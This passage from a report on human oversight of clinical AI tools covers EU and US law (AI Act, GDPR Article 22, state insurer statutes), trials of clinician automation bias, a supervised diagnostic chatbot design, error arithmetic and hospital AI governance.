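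The main reason for the delay was a shortage of technical standards, which give makers a recognised way to show that they comply. Europe's standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025, according to an October 2026 update to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025). By the time of that update, they had published one standard for high-risk systems, on quality management, and were still working on the rest. AESIA, Spain's AI supervisor, has issued a guideline on human oversight that makers can use in the meantime.

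Some tools will be exempt from the duties for longer. If a maker lawfully sells a system before 2 August 2028, that type and model stays exempt, including copies sold later, until its design changes significantly. A private hospital could buy such a tool in 2029 and have no duties under Article 26. Providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case, but the Act does not define "public authority", so it is unclear whether this deadline applies to many publicly funded hospitals. Products built on language models may lose the exemption sooner if regulators decide that replacing the underlying model is a significant change.

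Providers and deployers of any AI system must already take measures to support their staff's AI literacy, although the July amendment made clear that they need not guarantee any particular level of it.

The same amendment lets the Commission narrow some duties where device law already gives equal or better protection. The Commission must specify the details by 2 August 2027. It may narrow the provider's design duty under Article 14, but not the hospital's duty under Article 26 to assign competent people.

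A separate reform, the European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025), could go further. Sent to the Council in December 2025, it would revise the device rules and move them from Section A of the AI Act's first annex to Section B, where only a few of the Act's articles apply directly, and Articles 14 and 26 do not. The Commission would then have to take the Act's requirements into account when it writes detailed rules under device law, as Gleiss Lutz's *Healthcare and Life Sciences* explains. Device law mostly addresses manufacturers, so it might have no obvious place for a hospital's duty to staff its oversight properly.

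The May 2026 agreement kept medical devices in Section A. The industry association MedTech Europe describes this as a win for the Council, since Parliament had wanted a single set of duties under device law. Industry is still raising the issue, and both MedTech Europe and the law firm Taylor Wessing expect the argument to continue during the revision of device law.

That revision is still a proposal. Parliament's public health committee has adopted its position (Pharmazeutische Zeitung, *EU plant einfachere Zulassung von Medizinprodukten*), which largely keeps the Commission's version (RAPS, *EU Parliament’s public health committee approves MDR and IVDR revisions*). The full Parliament was due to vote in December 2026 (Redacción Médica, *La Eurocámara votará en diciembre la simplificación de los reglamentos*, 2026). Parliament and the Council must then agree on a common text.

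The proposal would also amend Rule 11. A Commission official told RAPS, a professional society for regulatory specialists, that the aim is to match software's class more closely to clinical risk and avoid pushing it into higher classes. The effect will probably be modest, according to Solicitors Journal. It could still affect oversight, because a tool that dropped to class I would no longer need a notified body and would generally cease to be high-risk under the AI Act.

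### When a score is itself the decision

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal effects or affects them in a similarly significant way. The Court of Justice reads this right as a prohibition, so an organisation can breach it even if nobody objects. The article has applied since 2018 and covers software of every class.

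Exceptions apply to decisions that are necessary for a contract with the person, authorised by a law with suitable safeguards, or based on the person's explicit consent. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can still demand human intervention, give their own view and contest the result. If the decision uses health data, the organisation must also have suitable safeguards and either the patient's explicit consent or a legal basis in substantial public interest.

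The EU's data protection authorities said in guidelines finalised in 2018 that a decision is solely automated unless a person with the authority and competence to change it is meaningfully involved. A person who routinely applies the output without influencing the result does not count. Hospitals will usually argue that their decisions aren't solely automated because a clinician makes them, but this is true only if the clinician's involvement meets that standard.

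The Court of Justice went further in December 2023, in case C-634/21. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, sold lenders scores that estimated how likely a person was to repay a debt. A woman refused a loan asked SCHUFA for details of how it had scored her. The agency gave her only a general outline, citing trade secrecy, and argued that the lender had made the decision. The German court hearing her case had found that lenders refused almost all consumer loan applications from people with insufficient scores.

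The Court held that calculating the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it to establish, carry out or end a contract. It interpreted "decision" broadly because it was concerned about a gap in protection. If only the lender's final step counted, the person would have to ask the lender for an explanation it generally didn't have, while the agency that had the explanation would fall outside Article 22.

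Suppose a company scores referrals to a specialist clinic, and the clinic turns away nearly everyone who scores below 20. The 2018 guidelines give loss of access to a health service as an example of a significant effect. Under the Court's reasoning, the company may be making the decision when it calculates the score, even if clinic staff sign every refusal letter. Calling the score "advisory" in the contract would do little to change that.

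An alert that sends a nurse to a patient's bedside is different because the nurse examines the patient and decides what to do. A patient whose score never triggers an alert is a harder case. If staff rely on alerts to choose whom to examine, a lawyer could argue that the hospital has drawn strongly on the score. The counterargument is that Article 22 requires a decision, and continuing a patient's ordinary care is not clearly one.

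How far the ruling applies to medicine is unsettled. It concerned credit contracts and two separate organisations, each of which could say the other was responsible. A hospital that runs its own score is responsible for both the calculation and the care, so there is no similar gap in responsibility, and a court might ask only whether a clinician meaningfully took part in the final decision.

A hospital will want evidence of how its staff use the score. How often they follow it is a poor measure on its own, because people should usually follow a good score. The measure is more useful when compared with the score's known error rate. If a score is wrong in about 5 of every 100 cases, clinicians who check carefully should depart from it a few times in every hundred. If they depart from it only once in a thousand cases, they probably either are not checking or cannot see the information that would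 reveal the errors.

A breach of Article 22 can bring a fine of up to €20 million or 4% of worldwide turnover, and the person affected can claim compensation. The Commission has proposed amending the GDPR as part of a wider package, but the amendments were still being negotiated in the summer of 2026, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*.

### American rules on coverage, diagnosis and therapy

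US law has no general counterpart to Article 22, and HIPAA gives patients no right to a human decision. The strictest US rules apply to insurers, which decide whether to pay for care a clinician has recommended. These rules matter to hospitals because an insurer's refusal to pay can end treatment as effectively as a doctor's order.

California's SB 1120, in force since January 2025, covers health plans and insurers that use AI or other software to review whether care is medically necessary. The software may not "deny, delay, or modify" care on the basis of medical necessity. Only a licensed physician, or another licensed professional competent in the clinical issues involved, may make that decision. That person must consider the treating clinician's recommendation and the patient's clinical history and individual circumstances. The software must not base a determination solely on data about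 groups of patients.

The prohibition covers denial, delay and modification, so an insurer could read it as allowing software to approve requests. But the next sentence of the statute reserves every determination of medical necessity for a professional. The reading that allows automated approval better fits the law's purpose of protecting patients from wrongful refusals. State regulators can inspect the software and penalise a plan that breaks the rules, and a wilful violation by a health plan can be a crime.

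Medicare Advantage plans, the private plans that cover more than half of people in Medicare, follow federal rules in force since January 2024. A plan must base decisions about medical necessity on the individual patient's medical history, the physician's recommendations and the clinical notes. Section 422.566(d) of the Medicare regulations requires a physician or other professional with relevant expertise to review any refusal on medical grounds before the plan issues it.

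The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), which runs Medicare, applied this to algorithms in guidance to plans in February 2024. A plan may use an algorithm to help predict how long a patient will need nursing care after leaving hospital, but it may not end payment on the prediction alone. It has to reassess the patient's condition first. CMS can fine a plan or suspend its enrolment, and patients can appeal. In November 2024 the agency proposed further safeguards specific to AI, but left them out of its April 2025 final rule.

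Software-assisted review reached traditional Medicare in January 2026, when CMS began a trial called WISeR in six states. Technology companies use AI and other tools to help screen requests for certain services, but only a licensed clinician may decide that a request fails Medicare's coverage criteria. The companies earn a share of the spending they avert, so they have a financial interest in those decisions.

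Requiring a doctor to make the refusal can be a very weak safeguard in practice. In 2023 ProPublica reported that doctors at the insurer Cigna had rejected more than 300,000 payment requests over two months, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, after software had flagged mismatches between tests and diagnoses. Cigna disputed the account and described the process as a routine check of billing codes. California and Medicare both list what a reviewer must consider, which would be hard to do in that time, but neither sets a minimum time. An Arizona law that applied from mid-2026 instead requires an insurer's medical director to personally review denials based on medical necessity, exercise independent medical judgement and not rely solely on a recommendation from any other source.

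Texas has separate laws for insurers and clinicians. SB 815, in force since September 2025, bars the companies that review treatment requests from using an automated decision system to make an adverse determination "wholly or partly". On a strict reading, this is tougher than California's law, because an algorithm's recommendation could count as partly making the decision even when a doctor signs the refusal.

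SB 1188, which took effect on the same day, is the closest of these laws to ordinary hospital care. A Texas practitioner may use AI for diagnostic purposes, including recommendations on diagnosis or treatment drawn from the patient's record, but she must act within the scope of her licence and review all records created with AI to the standards of the Texas Medical Board. This review duty applies to records, so if a doctor acts on a suggestion she reads on a screen and the software creates no record, the wording doesn't clearly require her to check the suggestion, although her ordinary professional duties still apply. Civil penalties range from $5,000 to $250,000 per violation, depending largely on intent, and licensing bodies can discipline the practitioner.

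Illinois went further for mental health care with its Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act, signed in August 2025, which allows only licensed professionals to provide therapy. They may use AI for administrative and supplementary support if they keep full responsibility for it. They may not let AI make independent therapeutic decisions or communicate therapeutically with clients, and they must review and approve any treatment plan or recommendation it generates. They also may not let AI detect emotions or mental states, and the statute makes no exception for output that a therapist reviews. A tool that flags signs of despair in a session transcript could therefore be unlawful even if the therapist checks every flag. Each violation can bring a civil penalty of up to $10,000.

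### The rules compared

| Rule | Who must decide or oversee | What the review must contain | If it is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Articles 14 and 26 (from August 2028 for devices) | Competent, trained staff with authority and support | Monitoring and the ability to override; case-by-case confirmation only if the instructions require it | Fines up to €15 million or 3% of turnover |
| GDPR, Article 22 | Someone with authority and competence to change the decision | Meaningful involvement in the decision | Unlawful unless an exception applies; fines up to €20 million or 4% of turnover |
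| California SB 1120 (insurers) | Licensed physician or competent licensed professional | Treating clinician's recommendation, clinical history and individual circumstances | Regulatory penalties; a wilful violation by a health plan can be a crime |
| Medicare Advantage (insurers) | Physician or other professional with relevant expertise, before a refusal | Individual history, physician's recommendations and clinical notes | CMS sanctions; patient can appeal |
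| Texas SB 815 (insurers) | A person, with no automated system deciding even partly | No list specific to AI | Action by the state insurance regulator |
| Texas SB 1188 (clinicians) | Practitioner acting within her licence | All records created with AI, to medical board standards | Penalties of $5,000 to $250,000; licence discipline |
| Illinois therapy law | Licensed professional | Review and approval of AI-generated recommendations and treatment plans | Penalty up to $10,000 per violation |

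## Arranging the clinician's review so that it catches errors

A law can require a clinician to review an AI's output, but whether she notices a mistake depends largely on how the hospital arranges the review. Some researchers have tested this by giving clinicians wrong advice and recording how often they accept it. Others have compared clinicians who use AI with clinicians who don't, and sometimes with the AI alone.

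### When the advice is wrong

Clinicians accepted faulty automated advice long before language models existed. *Black Box Warning*, an article on language models in infectious disease care, describes a study of electrocardiograms that computers had misread as showing atrial fibrillation, an irregular heart rhythm. Clinicians accepted the wrong reading in a quarter of cases, and 10% led to unnecessary drug treatment. Gaube and colleagues cite other studies, along with 2021 work by Gaube's own group, as evidence that human overseers can miss inaccurate outputs.

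The largest effect comes from the mammogram study by Dratsch and colleagues. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first 10 suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. According to *Augmentation or erosion?*, inexperienced readers rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. For moderately experienced readers, the figures were 81.3% and 24.8%, and even the most experienced group lost more than a third of its accuracy. Because the AI was simulated, the review warns against applying these figures directly to practice, where few hospitals would keep a product that was wrong 30% of the time.

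Training in AI doesn't remove automation bias. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a randomised trial held in Pakistan between June and August 2025. As NEJM Clinician summarises it, 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course on AI worked through six fictitious cases and could consult ChatGPT. The researchers gave one group error-free suggestions and planted clinically significant errors in the other group's suggestions. About 70% of each group consulted the tool, and the physicians exposed to errors scored significantly lower on diagnostic reasoning. All 44 had taken the course, so the trial can't show whether untrained physicians would have done worse.

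In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026), 46 dermatology physicians from 21 countries each answered 16 multiple-choice questions. After each answer, they saw a reply from a language model that had searched guidelines, textbooks and case reports, along with the sources it cited. The errors in these replies were the model's own. The physicians rated whether each source supported the reply and could then change their answer. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. They corrected 110 wrong answers but abandoned 23 right ones.

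In 48 of the 736 decisions, the physician was right at first and the model was wrong. Physicians kept their own answer in 31 of these. They did so in only 8 of the 23 cases where they thought at least one source supported the model's wrong answer, compared with 23 of the 25 where they thought none did. These groups are small, and the citations were not assigned at random, so persuasive sources may have accompanied harder questions. Still, the result raises the worry that links to sources are not enough to make a review safe.

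### When clinicians do better, and when the model does better alone

In a 2024 trial by Goh, Gallo and colleagues, access to GPT-4 did not significantly improve physicians' diagnostic reasoning, and GPT-4 alone did better than the physicians using it. Everett, Bunning and colleagues, in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (2026), tested whether a better-designed workflow would help. They prompted GPT-4 to analyse a case, compare its analysis with the clinician's, list where the two agreed and disagreed, and criticise both.

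Seventy US physicians worked through up to six written cases in an hour. Twenty-seven saw the AI's analysis before giving their own. The other 43 answered first, using ordinary resources such as Google or a medical reference site, and then consulted the AI. Graders scored each answer without knowing its source, using a 19-point scale that covered the possible diagnoses, the evidence for and against them, the final diagnosis and the next steps.

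Physicians who saw the AI first averaged 85%, and those who consulted it second averaged 82%, compared with a baseline of 75% without AI. The AI alone scored 87% according to the paper's results section and 90% according to its abstract. Its score did not differ significantly from either group's. The gains were largest in the final diagnosis and next steps, the parts that would affect a patient. In the group that consulted the AI second, scores on those parts rose in 36% of cases and fell in 8%.

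The trial's preprint, *From Tool to Teammate* (2025), explains that the baseline consists of the first answers from the physicians who later consulted the AI. Some of their improvement may therefore have come from a second look at the case. The researchers also planted no errors, so the trial shows how physicians work with a model that is usually right.

Trials of treatment decisions have had similar results. *GPT-4 assistance for improvement of physician performance on patient care tasks* tested 92 physicians on open-ended questions about managing patients. Those with GPT-4 scored higher but took longer, and they did not clearly outperform GPT-4 alone, according to *AI Consilium* (2026).

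*An auditable conditional-strategy framework for open-ended decision-making in complex lung cancer* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger study, in which 250 physicians in China wrote treatment plans. The researchers scored each plan from 0 to 100 by how fully it covered requirements that a specialist panel had set for the case. Unaided plans averaged 53.4, plans written with a searchable reference 61.1, and plans written with the AI system 66.3. The reference alone therefore provided more than half of the gain over unaided work. The system's own plans scored 19 points higher than those of the physicians it assisted. However, several of the researchers work for the company that makes the system, and a score for completeness favours software that lists conditions exhaustively.

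A clinician working with an AI can score below the AI alone, because clinicians reject good advice as well as accept bad advice. *Third annual transplant AI symposium* reports a talk by Pranav Rajpurkar of Harvard on a randomised study of 227 radiologists reading chest X-rays. The AI was more accurate than 78% of them on a standard measure, yet on average they gained nothing from its help. His team attributed this to the radiologists giving the AI's output too little weight, which it called "automation neglect". *Human–large language model collaboration in clinical medicine*, a meta-analysis by Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), found that clinicians working with a language model did not always beat the model alone, though it describes the evidence as highly uncertain.

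Some physicians conclude that clinicians should drop out of certain tasks. A paper covered by epocrates predicts that AI alone may soon provide better care than physician-controlled hybrids at five basic cognitive tasks. Two of its four authors hold commercial positions in autonomous care. The trials give this argument some support, but they used written cases, for which someone had already examined the patient and selected the relevant facts. They also mostly report average scores. A reviewer who lowers the average slightly by rejecting good suggestions could still be worth having if she stops the few that would kill a patient.

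### What happened in working clinics

The most detailed evidence from real care comes from 16 clinics that Penda Health runs in and around Nairobi. Clinical officers, who hold a three-year diploma, see most of the patients. From early 2024 they could press a button to send a patient's de-identified notes to GPT-4o and receive suggestions. For *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* (2026), Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues had physicians review 1,469 of these consultations.

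The reviewers found potentially harmful recommendations in 115 consultations (7.8%), including 37 (2.5%) that raised major safety concerns. Clinicians followed only 22% of the beneficial advice but fully or partly adopted the potentially harmful advice in 67 of the 115 cases (58%). Follow-up found no patient who had come to harm as a result.

That comparison probably exaggerates how readily clinicians were misled. In most of the cases with major concerns, the model had not flagged a mistake already in the clinician's notes. A clinician who then kept her original plan would count as having followed harmful advice. A single reviewer also raised 10 of the 37 major concerns. Still, a tool whose output supports a clinician's mistake has failed as a second opinion and gives her even less reason to reconsider.

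The same group then ran a randomised trial of a revised version, which checked notes automatically and displayed a green, yellow or red signal. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (2026) reports the results for 103 clinical officers and more than 9,000 patients. Treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of patients whose clinician had the tool and 2.0% of the others. After the researchers adjusted for differences between clinicians and clinics, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool, but the result was compatible with anything from a 45% reduction to an 8% increase. They had planned the trial to detect a halving of failures, so it could easily have missed a smaller benefit.

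Expert reviewers of the written record were more likely to find the diagnosis, notes and treatment plan adequate when the clinician had used the tool. They also examined 1,000 red alerts and judged the advice mostly or definitely safe in 918. Across all 1,000, clinicians followed the advice fully in 195 cases, partly in 573 and not at all in 232. The reviewers considered the clinician's response justified in only 284. In this trial, clinicians neglected sound advice much more often than they accepted dangerous advice.

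Reviewers may also get worse at catching errors over time. In a 2025 observational study of colonoscopy, doctors who had become used to AI assistance found fewer precancerous growths when working without it than they had before it was introduced. Other changes at the clinics could explain part of the drop. If the effect is real, a hospital that tests its clinicians' ability to catch errors only when it introduces a tool will later overestimate that ability.

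### Who forms a view first

A hospital can ask the clinician to commit to an answer before she sees the output, show her the output first, or give her a finished draft to sign. Everett and colleagues' results seem to favour showing the output first. Physicians who saw it first scored 8.9 points higher on the final diagnosis and next steps than those who consulted it second. Overall scores did not differ significantly, but the trial was only large enough to detect differences of about 10 points or more.

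Adopting more of the model's answers raises scores when the model is usually right, but does damage when it is wrong. Clinicians who write down their own answer before seeing the output have something to compare it with. They can still be misled. All of the physicians in Chanda and colleagues' study answered first, and they still gave up a correct answer in 17 of the 48 cases where the model was wrong. Writing the answer down first also leaves a record of which decisions the software changed, and whether for better or worse.

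The order can also influence the model. In the second-opinion group, physicians pasted their own answers into the software together with the case. Although the prompt told GPT-4 to analyse the case independently first, Everett and colleagues found that in a sample of 29 such cases, its list included all three of the physician's diagnoses 48% of the time, compared with 3% when it had not seen them. A second opinion influenced by the first is a poor check on it. A fairly simple remedy is for the software to run the model on the case alone and give it the clinician's answer only afterwards.

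Committing to an answer before seeing the assistant's output suits a diagnosis or a treatment plan, where the clinician can form a view from the facts she has. It makes little sense for a chart search. The doctor preparing a lumbar puncture asked whether her patient took an anticoagulant because she didn't know. Her best check would have been a source the assistant had not used, such as the pharmacy's dispensing record or the patient himself.

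Rajpurkar has proposed showing the AI's output only when the clinician is unsure. His team found that collaboration worked best when the clinician was uncertain and the AI was confident, and that uncertain AI advice harmed performance. His proposal would spare clinicians many unnecessary prompts, but it would not help a clinician who is confidently wrong.

### What the clinician sees, and how easily she can accept it

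An explanation may make an output more convincing without making its errors easier to find. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of medical education, reports that visual or written explanations do not consistently reduce automation bias and sometimes increase trust in wrong recommendations. It also reports that people defer to software more when its output is harder to check. *AI Consilium* describes a study in which explanations written by a language model made physicians more likely to agree with the diagnoses they were shown, even though the explanations contained significant errors.

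The clinician needs a quick way to check the output against a source other than the model, such as a link to the original note. But an accurate link can still mislead. In the lumbar puncture case, a link to the medication list would have supported the assistant's answer, and only the missing-input notice that the FDA recommends would have revealed the missing information.

None of these trials isolated the effect of pre-filling an order. The likely risk is that the suggestion becomes the default, which takes one click to accept and several to change. *Black Box Warning* cites a study in which erroneous alerts during electronic prescribing increased errors overall. A hospital could have the software name a high-risk drug and leave the clinician to enter the dose, but for a routine blood test the extra typing would probably take more attention than it saved.

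The time allowed for review matters as much as the layout. Hospitals often buy these tools to save time, yet Wang, Zhang and colleagues found no overall time saving in the three studies they could combine. On average, tasks took 0.4 minutes longer with AI, with a margin of more than four minutes either way. If a hospital books more patients because it assumes a tool saves time, clinicians may have less time to review the tool's output.

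### A finished draft for a doctor to approve

Google researchers have tested a design they call asynchronous oversight, in which the doctor is not present while the software talks to the patient (Vedadi, Barrett and colleagues, 2025, *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI*). Their system, g-AMIE, uses several components built on the language model Gemini 2.0 Flash.

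1. A dialogue component interviews the patient by text. It takes a general history, forms a list of possible diagnoses, asks questions to distinguish between them, and then summarises what it has learned for the patient to confirm or correct.
2. A guardrail component checks every reply before the patient sees it. If the reply contains a diagnosis or a recommendation specific to that patient, it rewrites the reply, up to three times.
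3. A third component writes a structured note covering the patient's account, objective findings, assessment and plan, and drafts a message to the patient.
4. A primary care doctor opens the case later in an interface that the researchers call the clinician cockpit. She can read the full transcript beside the note, and edit the note and the draft message.
5. She either approves the message or asks for a follow-up consultation. The patient receives no diagnosis or plan until she decides.

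The researchers tested the design with actors playing patients in 60 scenarios. For comparison, a group of early-career doctors and a group of nurse practitioners and physician assistants interviewed the same actors under the same restriction on giving advice. The overseeing doctors did not know who or what had conducted each interview, and the researchers told them to act as if they were responsible for the patient.

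g-AMIE withheld individual medical advice in 90% of consultations, about the same as the nurses and assistants (92%) and more than the doctors (72%). Its leading diagnosis was correct in 82% of scenarios, compared with 63% for the nurses and assistants and 53% for the doctors. Overseers approved its message, with or without edits, in 93% of scenarios. Reviewing a case took them about 40% less time than a full text consultation had taken doctors in an earlier study.

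The results for the review itself are less encouraging. The overseers' edits improved the quality of g-AMIE's diagnoses in only about 7% of scenarios and reduced it in 22%. Independent doctors rated the overseer's decision favourably in half of the g-AMIE cases. In most of the others, they thought the overseer had not edited the notes appropriately. Overseers also found the work demanding, partly because g-AMIE wrote much longer notes than the clinicians did.

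In the overseers' defence, Vedadi and colleagues report that the overseers consistently corrected facts that g-AMIE had made up. The graders may have had different ideas of a good note, and overseers couldn't ask the patient another question from the cockpit. The comparison groups also had no training in this unusual way of working, so the trial probably understates what clinicians can do. But the final results were good mainly because the draft was good. The researchers planted no dangerous errors, so nobody knows how many the overseers would have caught.

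Clinicians can supervise more closely, as they do at Alan Health, a telehealth company that assigns a doctor to every conversation with its chatbot. The doctor must rate each reply within 15 minutes and can take over the conversation. However, Vedadi and colleagues point out that the supply of clinicians limits how far such a service can grow.

### How many errors get through

The number of serious errors that reach patients depends heavily on the reviewer. Suppose a tool produces 10,000 outputs and 200 of them (2%) contain a serious error. If reviewers catch and correct 60% of these errors, they stop 120, and 80 reach patients.

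| Share of serious errors caught | Errors stopped | Errors that reach patients |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 200 |
| 20% | 40 | 160 |
| 42% | 84 | 116 |
| 60% | 120 | 80 |
| 80% | 160 | 40 |
| 95% | 190 | 10 |

The 42% row uses the share of harmful recommendations that clinicians in the Kenyan record review did not act on. This figure is a rough guide at best because most of those recommendations raised only minor concerns.

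A more accurate model does not guarantee that fewer errors reach patients, because reviewers may relax when the tool is nearly always right. Suppose the developer halves the error rate to 1%, so that 10,000 outputs contain 100 errors. If reviewers catch only 20% of them, 80 still reach patients. Reviewers who see one serious error in every 100 outputs also get very little practice at recognising such errors.

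Reviewers also reject some correct advice. Of the 10,000 outputs, 9,800 contain no serious error. If reviewers reject 5% of these, they discard 490 sound recommendations. Many of those rejections will do no harm because the clinician's alternative is just as good. If one in ten leads to a serious error, that adds 49 errors to the 80 that reviewers missed, for a total of 129. If one in four does, that adds a little over 120, and the total slightly exceeds the 200 errors expected without any review.

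In general, if *e* is the tool's rate of serious error, *c* the share that reviewers catch, *r* the share of sound outputs they reject and *h* the share of those rejections that cause a serious error, the expected number of serious errors in *N* outputs is:

*N* × [*e*(1 − *c*) + (1 − *e*)*rh*]

Review reduces serious errors only if *ec* is greater than (1 − *e*)*rh*. With the figures above, *rh* has to stay below about 1.2%. A better tool makes this condition harder to meet, because there are fewer errors to catch and more good advice to reject. The Kenyan trial suggests that wrongful rejection is common enough to matter, although many of the clinicians who rejected good advice would have made the same mistake without the tool.

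The formula treats all serious errors as equal, although some are worse than others, and it leaves out cases where the software should have raised an alert but didn't.

A hospital can use the same arithmetic to decide how to divide its reviewers' time. At two minutes each, 10,000 reviews take about 333 hours, or nearly three hours for each of the 120 errors caught. Suppose the hospital can identify 2,000 high-risk outputs that contain 150 of the 200 errors. In the same total time, reviewers could spend six minutes on each of those and one minute on each of the other 8,000. If six-minute reviews catch 90% of errors and one-minute reviews catch 20%, 55 errors reach patients instead of 80. These catch rates are invented, but a hospital could measure its own by planting known errors in test cases.

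### What a real review requires

The reviewer needs enough time to check each output against the patient's record. A hospital can find the minimum by timing experienced clinicians as they check a sample, then compare it with the time the rota allows. If a proper check takes four minutes and the rota allows one, the hospital has to cut the number of outputs, add staff or stop calling the process review.

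The clinician also needs information that the tool did not supply, which means access to the original record, the scan or the patient. A clinician who sees only the tool's summary can judge whether it is coherent, but a coherent summary can still omit a crucial fact.

A competent reviewer should be able to answer the clinical question without the software and know the kinds of mistakes it tends to make. The trial in Pakistan suggests that a course on AI is not enough by itself. Regular practice on cases without AI might help preserve clinical skill, and practice on cases with planted errors would show clinicians which errors they miss. There is little evidence yet for either kind of practice.

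Finally, the clinician must be able to reject an output on her own authority. Rejecting it should take no more effort than accepting it and should not count against her productivity figures. Gaube and colleagues distinguish the person who corrects a single output from those who watch for patterns across many cases and can change or withdraw the system. A ward nurse can dismiss a bad alert, but she can't see that the same fault has appeared on six other wards. The hospital therefore needs someone who collects reports of such faults and has the authority to switch the tool off, including at night. It also needs enough staff to work without the tool, because staff who can't run the ward without it will find reasons to leave it on.

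## Testing a tool before use and monitoring it afterwards

A clinician who reviews a tool's outputs one patient at a time can't tell whether it is wrong in 1% of cases or 5%, or whether it has become less reliable since last year. A hospital can find out only by testing the tool on many patients before launch and continuing to count errors afterwards. The usual procedure has six steps.

1. Staff enter the tool in an inventory of all the AI the hospital uses.
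2. A committee reviews the tool, rates its risk and decides what it must achieve in testing.
3. Analysts run it on the records of the hospital's own past patients.
4. The tool runs silently on current patients, and the people treating them don't see its outputs.
5. One or two wards use it for a limited period.
6. The hospital launches it more widely and monitors it, with thresholds for pausing or withdrawing it.

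Most faults should come to light by the fourth step, before anyone's care depends on the tool.

### What the Joint Commission and CHAI recommend

No federal law requires the whole procedure. The closest thing to a national standard is *The Responsible Use of AI in Healthcare*, which the Joint Commission and the Coalition for Health AI (CHAI) released on 17 September 2025 (American Hospital Association, *Joint Commission unveils first AI guidance*, 2025). The Joint Commission accredits most US hospitals, and CHAI is a membership body of health systems, patient groups and technology companies.

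The guidance has seven elements: governance, patient privacy and transparency, data security, quality monitoring, reporting of safety events, assessment of risk and bias, and training. Before buying a tool, a hospital should ask the developer how it tested the tool for its intended use and checked it for bias, and whether it will tune or validate the tool on a sample that represents the hospital's patients. After launch, the hospital should keep validating the tool, compare its outputs with known values, make sure it uses current data, and report persistent errors to leaders and the vendor. The frequency of these checks should depend on how closely the tool is tied to care decisions and what could go wrong if it performs badly.

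*Joint Commission and CHAI Release Guidance on Responsible Use of AI*, a summary by the law firm Fenwick, notes that these recommendations are non-binding. They also set no minimum sample, acceptable error rate or interval between checks, so one hospital could follow them by reviewing 50 outputs a year and another by reviewing 5,000.

A set of governance playbooks and a voluntary certification build on the guidance. CHAI (2026) published the playbooks in May, with baseline controls in eight areas, from AI policy to vendor management. The Joint Commission launched the certification in June for hospitals and health systems, and it does not validate individual AI products, as 24x7 reported. Hackensack Meridian Health (2026), a New Jersey network, announced in July that it was the first health system to earn the certification.

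The Joint Commission deliberately kept the certification loose. Its chief digital officer, William Walders, told Healthcare Dive that an early version was more prescriptive about who should sit on a governance committee. The organisation dropped the idea because in a small clinic the chief operating officer may also fix the boiler and draw blood. That is a sensible concession to rural hospitals, but it means a purchaser or patient can infer only that a certified hospital has a process for checking its tools, not that any particular tool works there.

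### The inventory and the committee

Before a hospital can test its AI tools, it has to know which ones it has. *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals* (Richwine, Everson and Nong, 2026) found that 81% of hospitals in a 2025 national survey used AI, and that those with at least one of 16 listed uses reported about nine on average. Three-quarters of the hospitals using AI had models from the developer of their electronic record system. Such models can arrive in a software update without a new purchase, so staff who list tools from purchase orders will miss some of them.

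A useful entry lists the tool's purpose, version and owner, who sees its output, the threshold at which it alerts, and the date of its last test. It should also record whether the tool uses age, sex, race or disability as an input, because a federal rule discussed below requires this check.

Someone has to decide what belongs on the list. Walders recalled a hospital asking whether the AI in its laundry's washing machines needed review. He thought it didn't, because a washing machine makes no clinical decisions, but he said it was the right question to start with. The Institute for Healthcare Improvement (IHI), a non-profit that works on the quality of care, also recommends in *AI Governance* that the committee define explicitly which AI it governs.

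The Joint Commission and Coalition for Health AI suggest a committee of executives, clinicians, and specialists in IT, safety reporting, security and compliance, along with representatives of staff and patients. An existing quality or safety committee can do this work if somebody on it understands the technology. The hospital's board should hear regularly how the tools are performing.

The committee first rates the risk. CHAI's *AI Governance in Community Health* (2026) describes a rating tool that scores several features as low, medium or high risk, including how hard the output is to monitor and how much time staff would have to intervene if it were wrong. The chart assistant from earlier sections would be rated high risk for closeness to the patient, because a professional uses its answers in clinical judgement. It would also be rated high risk for data transparency if its maker had built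 it on another company's model and could share nothing about the training data.

On human oversight, however, the assistant would be rated low risk, because CHAI gives that rating to any tool whose output a relevant expert always reviews before acting on it. This is too generous, since a doctor reviewed the assistant's answer before the lumbar puncture and missed the error. A committee would do better to start with a medium or high rating and lower it after measuring how many errors the reviewers catch.

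The committee should also write down what result would stop the project. IHI recommends explicit thresholds for deciding whether to go ahead. These work best if set before anyone sees the results, because a team that has spent six months installing a tool is likely to find reasons to accept a mediocre score.

### The duty to look for discriminatory tools

Part of this review is a legal duty. Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act, the US health insurance law of 2010, forbids discrimination by race, colour, national origin, sex, age or disability in health programmes that receive federal money, which nearly every hospital does. A 2024 regulation, 45 CFR 92.210, applies this to decision support. Its text, in eCFR's *Nondiscrimination in Health Programs or Activities* (2024), has three parts:

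- A hospital must not discriminate through its use of patient care decision support tools.
- It has an ongoing duty to make reasonable efforts to identify tools with inputs that measure any of the six characteristics.
- For each tool it identifies, it must make reasonable efforts to reduce the risk of discrimination.

The definition covers any tool, "automated or non-automated", that a hospital uses to support clinical decisions, including paper scoring charts and language models. It applies whether or not the FDA regards the software as a device. Most risk scores use age or sex, often for good medical reasons, so the search will turn up many harmless tools. If a language model processes clinical notes, those notes will probably include all six characteristics.

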